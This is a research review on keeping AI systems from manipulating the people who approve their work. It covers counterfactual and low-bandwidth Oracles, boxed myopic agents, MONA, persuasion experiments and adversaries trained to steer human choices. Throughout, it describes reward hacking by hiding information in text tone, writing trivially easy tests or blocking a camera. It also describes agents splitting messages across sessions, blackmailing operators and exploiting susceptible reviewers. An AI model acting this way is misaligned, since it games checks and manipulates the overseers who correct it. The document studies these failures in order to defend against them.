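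Some useful questions have no obvious measure of success. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle, gives the example of choosing one of a million research projects, an answer of about 20 bits. The funder supports the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and a year later rewards the Oracle if its choice did better. People can judge which project did better. The Oracle then still has a reason to please the judges, but it can do so only through its choice of project.

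### When safe answers combine

Two answers from L can be dangerous together even if every answer in L has been checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. The pairs form a new list, L × L, with 1,024 entries that nobody has checked. If the designers can verify the first half before they ask for the second, they can reward the first Oracle and shut it down, so it has no reason to prepare a message for the second to complete. If they can judge only the whole answer, both Oracles may gain by assembling a dangerous one.

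A per-reviewer budget has the same weakness. A reviewer with a lifetime limit of 20 decisions, who sees one of 32 approved messages each time, receives up to 100 bits, which allows about 10^30 possible sequences of messages. The budget may stop the system from learning much about the reviewer but still let it send a long message in pieces. Dividing the sessions among five systems, four each, does not reduce the total. A bandwidth cap, like a budget, therefore has to count systems that could share a goal as one. Copies of one model might even work out, without communicating, which piece each should send.

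Approvals can combine dangerously too. One request might be to copy customer records into a shared folder, and another, a week later, to give a contractor access to that folder. Each looks reasonable to someone who has not seen the other. Rotation and fresh reviewers make the combination harder to notice, because different people are likely to handle the two requests. The company needs a record of everything it has already approved, and a person or program that checks each new request against it.

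### Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can write answers of any length. On a small random fraction of questions, say 1%, the company hides the answer from everyone. This is an erasure. A program stores the hidden answer, waits for the true outcome and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. On the other 99% of questions, the company ends the episode with a reward of zero and only then reads the answer. The reward is

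R = I_E · S(F, o).

I_E is 1 if an erasure, E, happens and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity the Oracle is asked about, and o is the Oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is highest when the Oracle reports its true expectation of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is an example.

The Oracle gains no reward by manipulating its reader. If somebody reads the answer, the manipulation may succeed, but the reward is already fixed at zero. The reward depends on the answer only if an erasure happens, and then nobody reads it. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. The Oracle must not be able to tell beforehand whether an erasure will happen, or it would have no reason to be accurate on the questions whose answers people do read.

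In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The trained Oracle's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read its forecasts. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if people read the forecast. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy when its forecasts are read would do best to forecast 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, and it would raise the company's profit by three quarters.

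The design works only for questions that a program can score without anyone having read the answer. A question about a share price in three months qualifies, but one about whether a medical treatment works qualifies only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The Oracle cannot predict what will happen once people act on its advice. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions asked it to predict what people would produce if they did a difficult task themselves. The company with 20 reviewers could ask for the security report that a reviewer would write unaided. After an erasure, a reviewer would write the report and a program would score how similar the Oracle's version was to it. The winning entrant warned that an Oracle might write text that exploits the scoring program.

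Erasure also fails if people can get a similar answer another way. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect that people who lose an answer will rephrase the question and ask again, so that the outcome depends on an Oracle's answer after all. Two companies could cause the same problem by asking separate Oracles about semiconductor prices. Each Oracle would assume that people read the other's forecast but not its own, and the two could settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy. The contest also showed that if Oracles make predictions about overlapping periods, a harmful message from the future could pass back from one to the next. To prevent this, a commenter proposed that after an erasure, Oracles not be used for N days on any question that looks N days ahead.

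These precautions make training slow. With 500 questions a week and a 1% erasure rate, the company gets about five scored answers a week, so collecting 1,000 takes nearly four years. If the questions are about events a month ahead and the company follows the commenter's rule, it gets on average one working day of answers before each month-long pause. Making erasures rarer would make the pauses less frequent but slow the training further.

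### A sealed room with one operator

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies the single-episode idea to a system that can hold a conversation. Its boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and exchanges text with a human operator, who also types in its rewards. The agent chooses its messages to maximise its total reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, with zero reward for any remaining steps. By the time the operator can do anything outside, the agent's rewards for the episode are final, so it gains nothing by persuading the operator to act for it there.

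The room does not protect the operator's judgement. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and that correct ones get more reward only if the operator can recognise them. They consider this kind of deception correctable, because if a solution turns out to be faulty, the operators can return and ask for the best argument against the next one. They also discuss blackmail, in which the agent demands high reward and threatens damage outside the room. They reply that the agent can affect the outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

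The agent also bases its predictions on the history of every earlier episode, so if it learns in episode 3 that an operator approves anything with a passing test, it can use this in episode 300. But it has no reason to tell the truth in one episode to earn trust for a lie in a later one, or to use an episode on a weak argument just to see the reaction. When it needs to explore, a human mentor chooses its actions.

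Fresh reviewers and hidden identities limit what the system can learn about a person, whatever it is trying to achieve. A single-episode reward removes the incentive to cultivate a reviewer for later, but the system can still use anything it happens to have learned and benefit from trust it didn't try to earn. A company that wants both protections has to erase the system's memory between sessions as well as limit its reward to a single episode.

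Even the incentive may remain after the door is locked. The agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and that an operator it had tricked could later change that number. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs more memory if it also tracks the effects of the agent's actions outside the room. Given this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually settles on models in which outside events cannot affect its current reward, with a probability approaching 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe.

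In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence for the assumption in ten simulated control tasks. Successful programs for tasks with more variables tended to use larger neural networks, from 20 units in the widest layer for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units, so task difficulty may explain much of the pattern. They acknowledge that the result is preliminary. The proof also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and the algorithm requires far too much computation for any computer to run.

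### Approval one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests a practical method related to this idea on language models. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers would not want, and focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which raises the reward on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits an early action with the rewards that follow it. For example, if flattering a reviewer on Monday helps get a bad request approved on Friday, training reinforces the flattery.

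MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits each action only with

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Monday's flattery then earns credit only if the overseer approves of it on Monday. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later situations and rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, so MONA does nothing about a single flattering answer. How much counts as a step therefore matters. If a company treats a week-long conversation as one step, MONA permits any manipulation that fits inside the week.

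In the experiment closest to human review, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its later decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The same change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

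In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs passed them but did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it wrote better programs, though they scored lower on its own tests. The third experiment used a simple grid world, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that, after ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. None of the three experiments involved a human reviewer.

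The protection disappears if approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with a separate decision-making model that no longer learned, and rewarded each summary according to that model's decision. The trained model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time to influence the fixed model's decisions. A company would recreate this incentive if it rewarded each message according to whether the reviewer eventually approved the request.

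Someone still has to supply the forward-looking approval, and human judgement is expensive. Heath tried replacing it with simple programs trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at its task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

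### Whether a trained system cares only about its episode

All the single-episode designs depend on the system pursuing single-episode reward. In the comments on Armstrong's Oracle paper, a reader asked whether he was "just assuming that the AI will play nice". Armstrong replied that designers give the Oracle its goal, so they can in theory define that goal to cover one episode and train the Oracle accordingly. But training determines which behaviour earns reward, and a trained system may have other reasons for behaving that way. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot rule out longer-term aims from other sources, although it removes the incentive that training would otherwise create.

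*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. A system that cares only about the present episode presses it, and one that looks further ahead does not. If training never includes a choice with later consequences, the two systems behave identically, so the developer cannot tell them apart. Adding such choices would help, but a system with long-term aims could press the button whenever it suspected a test. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training produces single-episode Oracles by default, but they know of no way to guarantee or check this.

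A company can also reward long-term influence by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the designers want the short-sighted choice. Adding an outer round of selection, which copies the learners that score best over a longer period, can favour the far-sighted choice. If the company trains ten versions of its system on single-episode rewards and each quarter keeps the one with the highest approval rate, versions that happen to build up influence over reviewers will tend to survive, even though no training step rewarded them for it.

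The protection from a single-episode goal could also fail without any mistake by the company. If a system expects its copies to reason as it does, it may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs and act for their joint benefit. Rubi and Johannes argue that this could undo the protection. Redwood Research considers whether a reward-seeking system might also respond to the prospect of a reward that someone computes long after the episode ends. Limits on access and a short list of permitted answers are more robust to these possibilities, because they also restrict a system with long-term aims.

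### The cost in usefulness

The limits that make either Oracle robust also prevent users from asking whatever they like or holding long discussions to clarify terms, as Armstrong points out in his contest post. This is a bigger problem for a reviewer than for most users. Five bits cannot convey a thousand-line code change or explain why it is safe, and a reviewer who cannot ask questions may refuse good requests or approve bad ones. A company could reduce the problem by narrowing only the channel for the system's own arguments and having a separate test server send results straight to the reviewer. This helps with claims that a program can check, but much less with questions such as whether a design is sensible. Experiments are needed to measure how much persuasive power a system loses when its messages are shorter or slower.

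MONA restricts what a system can learn to do. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who rewarded only moves that looked promising would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time, and to reserve MONA for more capable systems or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

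## Persuasion experiments on message length, speed, repetition and knowledge of the person

In a growing number of experiments, chatbots try to change paid volunteers' opinions, mostly about politics. One experiment measured how much less persuasive an AI system became when its replies were both shorter and slower. Others compared one conversation with many, which is relevant to per-reviewer budgets, or varied what the chatbot knew about the person, which is relevant to hiding reviewers' identities. None of the volunteers was reviewing an AI system's work.

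### Shorter and slower replies

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark's newsletter summarised. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

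Members of the public acting as persuaders moved opinion by 4.7 points. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people moved it by 7.2 points, and professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of such conversations, moved it by 6.9. The researchers also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI systems in the first two experiments moved it by 13.9 points.

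For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after another eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

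The same experiment included an AI system whose reply length and speed were limited to match the debaters'. Its target length averaged 51 words, and its replies arrived after an average of 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Checkable claims per conversation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
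| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | 13.9 |
| AI with both limits | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | 9.7 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.5 | 9.7 |

The limits therefore removed 4.2 of 13.9 points, or about 30% of the effect, with a margin of error of roughly 20% to 40% based on the uncertainty in the 4.2 points. The limited AI still moved opinion twice as far as an ordinary member of the public. If the same proportion held in a company where persuasive messages cause ten wrong approvals a week, limits like these would prevent three.

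The limits removed more than 80% of the AI's text but less than a third of its persuasive effect. Both versions of the AI held conversations of about the same number of exchanges, but the limited one wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the other about 1,900. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Across their experimental groups, the logarithm of this number predicted persuasion well, so each extra claim added less than the one before. The volunteers' ratings fit this explanation. The limits lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only about half as much.

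A tighter word limit would probably reduce the effect further, but the debaters' results suggest the reduction might be small. Before coaching, the debaters made only about three checkable claims per conversation and still moved opinion by 8.3 points.

Because the researchers always applied the two limits together, nobody knows how much each contributed. A word limit directly reduces the number of claims. A delay could give the reader time to think of objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to do so. It is also possible that the word limit produced the whole effect. A company that adopts only one of the limits can't assume it will get the 30%. The delay also means about nine minutes of waiting per request, assuming six replies at 92 seconds each. For a reviewer with 25 requests a week, that is about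 four hours, unless the reviewer does other work in between.

The experiment's word limit was also looser than a company's would be. The models often ignored the requested length, so the researchers adjusted the request each day until the overall average was right. Some replies ran well over 51 words. A program that cuts off every message at a fixed length would be stricter, but its effect on persuasion is untested.

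The company with 20 reviewers might use a 200-word form and allow no conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 people, tested a similar limit. Some volunteers read a single 200-word message from an AI system, while others discussed the issue with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect. Removing all interaction reduced persuasion about as much as the length and speed limits did in 2026. The two reductions may overlap, because a single message also contains fewer claims than a conversation, so a company cannot simply add them.

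These volunteers only reported an opinion, whereas a reviewer also has to act. In the fourth experiment of 2026, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. That experiment did not test limits, and there is some reason to doubt that they would work as well on actions as on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues say their earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), showed that conversations dense with information are best at changing opinions but less effective at moving people to political action. A limit that works mainly by reducing information could therefore affect approvals less than opinions.

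### Repeated contact and lasting effects

Most of this research measures the effect of one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

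This may not show that repetition is harmless, because the covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when they raised the subject. Many people could use a chatbot every day for eight weeks and hardly mention economic policy, so the participants may have encountered very little persuasion despite frequent use. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

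*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A voter can avoid the first step by closing the window, but a reviewer's job is to read every request. Reviewers are therefore more like the group that had the open conversation, except that they have one about every request. The result for covert influence suggests that a system that slightly slants its routine messages, without ever arguing for anything, may have little effect, at least over eight weeks.

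The effect of a conversation fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third of the effect remained among US voters who had talked to a partisan chatbot before the 2024 election, according to one of the researchers in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their volunteers again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

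If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, only about 1% would remain after five months. About 15% of the AI systems' effect remained, so a small part of it seems to last much longer than the rest, although these figures come from different experiments.

Persuasion may last longer for judgements about particular cases than for opinions on policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a harsher or more lenient view. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell by about half a point on a nine-point scale and had not recovered two weeks later. The sample was small. The chatbot also argued for leniency only when the first rating was high, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people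 answer again, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

A reviewer who decides immediately after reading the system's message does so when its persuasive effect is strongest, so later fading offers no protection. A company could require a pause between reading and deciding, but the earliest follow-up in these experiments was at two weeks, so they don't show how much waiting overnight would help. Waiting a month would remove more than half of the effect, but most approvals would then come too late to be useful.

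Fading matters more for how the effect builds up across sessions. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives a month. With one conversation a month, the total effect on a reviewer would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation. With daily conversations, the effect would have little time to fade, and the total could rise much higher unless later conversations add less than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

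Attachment can also grow with repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour towards users. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation.

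At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended, however, grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. When the study ended, people could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and the odds that they did so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. These results need some caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, and most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

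Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, and found it was 2.7 points higher with relationship-seeking versions. The topic made a bigger difference. Reliance was 7 points higher among people who discussed emotional matters than among people who discussed politics in the first week, and 10 points higher in the fourth. Requests for approval are more like the political conversations, so a company may be able to slow the growth of reliance by keeping the system to its task. These results don't show that attachment leads to bad approvals, since a reviewer could grow fond of a system and still refuse its requests.

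### What a budget should count

A per-reviewer budget could limit the number of sessions, the total time or the length of each session, and the experiments give different reasons for each.

A limit on sessions can't prevent the effect of the first conversation, which can be large. It is meant to prevent effects that take many sessions, such as trial and error on one person or growing attachment. Even for these, the limit may have to be very low. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, relationship-seeking versions of the AI moved people's view of it from tool towards friend by about 14 points. This difference was already present after the first week's five conversations and did not change significantly afterwards. The company's reviewers each handle 25 requests in their first week.

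A limit on total time has different weaknesses. Two hours could be one long session or 12 short ones, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about long sessions, since a typical conversation lasted under 15 minutes. Time is also a poor measure of how much persuasion takes place, because an AI system that answers instantly in 294 words can make far more claims in ten minutes than one held to human speed. Limiting only time would reward the system for fitting more claims into each minute.

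Limiting how much the system can write about each decision has the best evidence behind it, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised experiment. The limit has to apply to each decision and not just each session, or the system could send a long argument in pieces. The company could also limit sessions per month to restrict trial and error, and space them out so that effects have time to fade. A limit on minutes would still help with fatigue.

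### How much the system gains from knowing the person

Hiding a reviewer's identity is useful only if knowing about the reviewer makes an AI system more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested three ways of personalising a system's arguments. Researchers gave the system the person's initial opinion and the reason for it, trained it on conversations labelled with personal details such as age and party, or used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

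In the same experiments, the most effective general instruction, given in the same form for everybody, told the AI to supply facts and evidence. It produced a total effect of 10.6 points, 2.3 more than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Personalisation added about a fifth as much as that 2.3-point gain. Training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies persuade people also added 2.3 points for models with downloadable weights. Learning the population effect therefore added several times as much as using what the AI knew about the individual.

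*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from personalisation. Its two experiments covered immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and school education, with 1,819. Some participants read a general message written by GPT-4, and others read one it had tailored to their politics, religion, income and other background details. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the general one.

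In those experiments, only the comparison between the two messages fairly tests tailoring, because GPT-4 had the person's background in both kinds of conversation. The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could not reliably detect a gain of 0.43, or even a gain of 1 point, which would have made a 3-point message a third more effective. Argyle and colleagues therefore rule out a large advantage from this kind of tailoring, but not a modest one.

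Salvi and colleagues did find an advantage from tailoring in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). As Teng and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters on 30 political issues when it had their opponents' personal information. Argyle and colleagues list an earlier version of the paper among the studies that found significant benefits from tailoring.

The difference in results may come partly from what each study compared. An AI system with personal information can be more persuasive than a human because it argues better, uses the information well, or both. To isolate the value of the information, researchers have to compare the AI with and without it, as Argyle and colleagues did with their two messages and *The Levers of Political Persuasion* did on a much larger scale. The studies also used different formats. In a debate, the AI can use personal details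 to answer objections as they arise, but in a single message it has only one chance to use them.

Format cannot explain everything, since the 2025 experiments with 76,977 people also used conversations and found that personalisation added only 0.43 points. But in those experiments, even the AI without personalisation learned something about each person, because people reveal their opinions and reasons as they talk. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having information in advance, beyond what the AI learns in about seven exchanges. If a company hides a reviewer's name but allows a long chat, the AI may still learn much of what the company was trying to hide.

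These gains look like the low end of the earlier ten-approach example, where perfect knowledge of a reviewer raised the system's success rate only from 55% to 56%. If real reviewers are like this, rotation and hidden identities can prevent only a small part of the manipulation.

However, the experiments set a lower bound on person-specific effects, because the AI systems knew little about each person. A system cannot learn from a reviewer's age, religion and party that the reviewer approves anything with a passing test. It would need repeated trials on that reviewer to find this out, which no system in these experiments had. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that harder-to-obtain information might be more useful.

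Kirk and colleagues came somewhat closer by giving some of their models access to all of a participant's earlier chats. Participants rated these models' memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for models without access, but the access made little difference to most outcomes. This suggests that a record of past conversations doesn't automatically give a model much more influence over someone, although these models were not trying to change anyone's mind and had no measure of success to learn from.

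To measure person-specific effects directly, researchers would have to try each of several approaches on the same people more than once and check whether each person's most persuasive approach stayed the same. If it did, they could estimate how much a system would gain by finding it. If it changed from one attempt to the next, a system could learn little about how to persuade that person, however long it had access.

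People also differ by group in some ways. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The AI model influenced financial choices most and health choices least, and the results from India differed from those in the other two countries. Pooled search can find such group differences, so an AI system could still use them if a reviewer's name were hidden but their country or job were shown.

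### From policy opinions to a reviewer's decision

A trained reviewer may be harder to persuade than a paid volunteer, mainly because a reviewer can check claims. The volunteers in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and how strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false. A reviewer who checks claims would catch some of the false ones, but a short deadline or a convincing forgery would reduce that advantage.

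Expertise seems to help only a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were members of the public, and they differed in knowledge much less than a novice and a security engineer do.

Reviewers also know that they are dealing with an AI system that might mislead them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides some evidence that this kind of preparation helps. But Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning.

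Other differences make reviewers more exposed than participants in the experiments. The political experiments may exaggerate AI's influence in everyday life, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside research studies. One likely reason is that few people will sit through a 14-minute argument with a chatbot unless someone pays them, but a company pays its reviewers to give the system their attention. A reviewer may also be seeing the same kind of request for the twentieth time that day, whereas a participant comes fresh to a single conversation.

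A change in opinion doesn't translate directly into a number of approvals either. Suppose a reviewer approves a request when their confidence in it is above 50 out of 100. A 10-point rise gets a request approved if it starts at 45, but not if it starts at 20. The damage therefore depends on how many bad requests start just below 50, and a system that chooses its own requests could submit more of these. Among the 2026 volunteers who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders.

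People can also change their judgement of a case without changing what they do about it. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot led people to judge an act less wrong, but it did not significantly change how severely they wanted to punish it. A reviewer might similarly view a request more favourably and still refuse it because the rules require a second test. Clear rules for approval could reduce a persuasive message's effect on the decision, though none of these experiments tried them.

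Averages also hide the few highly susceptible people, who matter most when a single approval can do serious harm. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest didn't move. Some users have had months-long conversations with chatbots that affected them far more than anything in these experiments.

The company could test the effect of message length and speed directly by planting faulty requests among real ones, varying both at random in the system's messages, and counting the wrong approvals. Suppose reviewers approved 14% of the faulty requests when messages were unrestricted and 10% when they were restricted. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,000 planted requests in each group. If it planted 25 a week among its 500, the test would take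 about 80 weeks, and longer if its 20 reviewers differ widely in leniency. Several companies could get an answer much sooner by running the same test together.

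## Experiments that train a system against people or models of people

Most of the AI systems in those persuasion experiments had no special training in persuasion. Other researchers have trained systems to steer people or win their approval, then tested them on people who had no part in the training. If what a system learns in training also works on new people, fresh reviewers are a weak defence.

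### An adversary that practised on a model of human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the clearest test in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first fitted a small neural network, the learner model, to records of people doing a simple task while nobody was trying to influence them. The learner model predicts a person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the learner model. The adversary played the task against the learner model repeatedly and earned a reward whenever the model behaved as the adversary was meant to make it behave. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new people recruited online.

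Training directly on people would have been too slow. For the first task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained 18 versions of the adversary for up to 900,000 steps each. If every step had needed a choice from a person, at one choice a second, a 900,000-step run would have taken more than ten days.

In that task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times, and some choices earn a cent. The adversary tries to make the person prefer one square. Before each choice, it decides which squares would pay, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. In the second task, people see 350 shapes and must press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind. The adversary controls only the order of the shapes. The third task is a ten-round investment game. The person invests some of 20 units, the amount triples, and the adversary decides how much to return. One version of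 this adversary aims for the highest profit and another for equal earnings.

| Task | People behind the learner model | New people tested | Result on the new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Rare and common shapes | 770 | 139 | Made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment game | 232 | 209 (profit), 155 (equal earnings) | The first adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random, and the second left a smaller gap in earnings |

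Everyone in the third column was new to the adversary, but it still worked on them. In the first task it had reached 76.4% against the learner model, and it kept about three quarters of its advantage over an even split when used on these new people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that some of the loss came from differences between the two groups.

In two of the tasks, the squares and the investments, the adversary saw each new person's choices and adapted to them, getting up to 100 reactions in a single session. A company that used a new reviewer for every session would not prevent this kind of adaptation if the sessions were long. In the shapes task, the adversary was open-loop, meaning it received no information about the person it faced, but it still raised errors by 23%. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test new people on the same task both with and without feedback, so the effect of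 the feedback can't be measured from their results.

The experiments did show that an adversary's success depends heavily on training against the right model. Another adversary, trained on an artificial learning algorithm, steered that algorithm to the target about 73% of the time, but managed only 58% against the learner model fitted to humans. The adversary trained on the human model did similarly poorly against the algorithm, at 55%. Each lost roughly 70% to 80% of the advantage held by an adversary trained on the model being tested.

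These tasks are very different from reviewing software. The participants earned 40 cents plus small bonuses, and those choosing between two squares had no evidence to check. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model fitted to ordinary behaviour may predict badly once an adversary pushes people into situations not covered by the original data.

But the learner model needed only records of ordinary behaviour. If the 484 people behind the first model made 100 choices each, it was trained on about 48,000 choices. The company with 20 reviewers logs 26,000 decisions a year. A decision on a real request depends on far more than a choice between squares does, so the same number of records would be less informative. Still, a system that could read the log could begin practising on a model of the reviewers without trying anything suspicious on a real person.

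In *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined which parts of such a model the adversary exploits. They fitted networks with only four internal units, few enough to inspect one by one. In the task with two squares, the adversary changed how people responded after a choice that earned nothing, but had no detectable effect on their responses to rewards. A person's starting pattern also predicted how far the adversary could shift them (correlation −0.60). Part of this correlation may be an artefact, because people who start at an extreme tend to move towards the middle anyway. George and colleagues want to use the fitted model for safety, by watching for drift in it before the drift shows up in behaviour. A system with the same model could use it to pick out the most susceptible reviewers.

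### Training on approval

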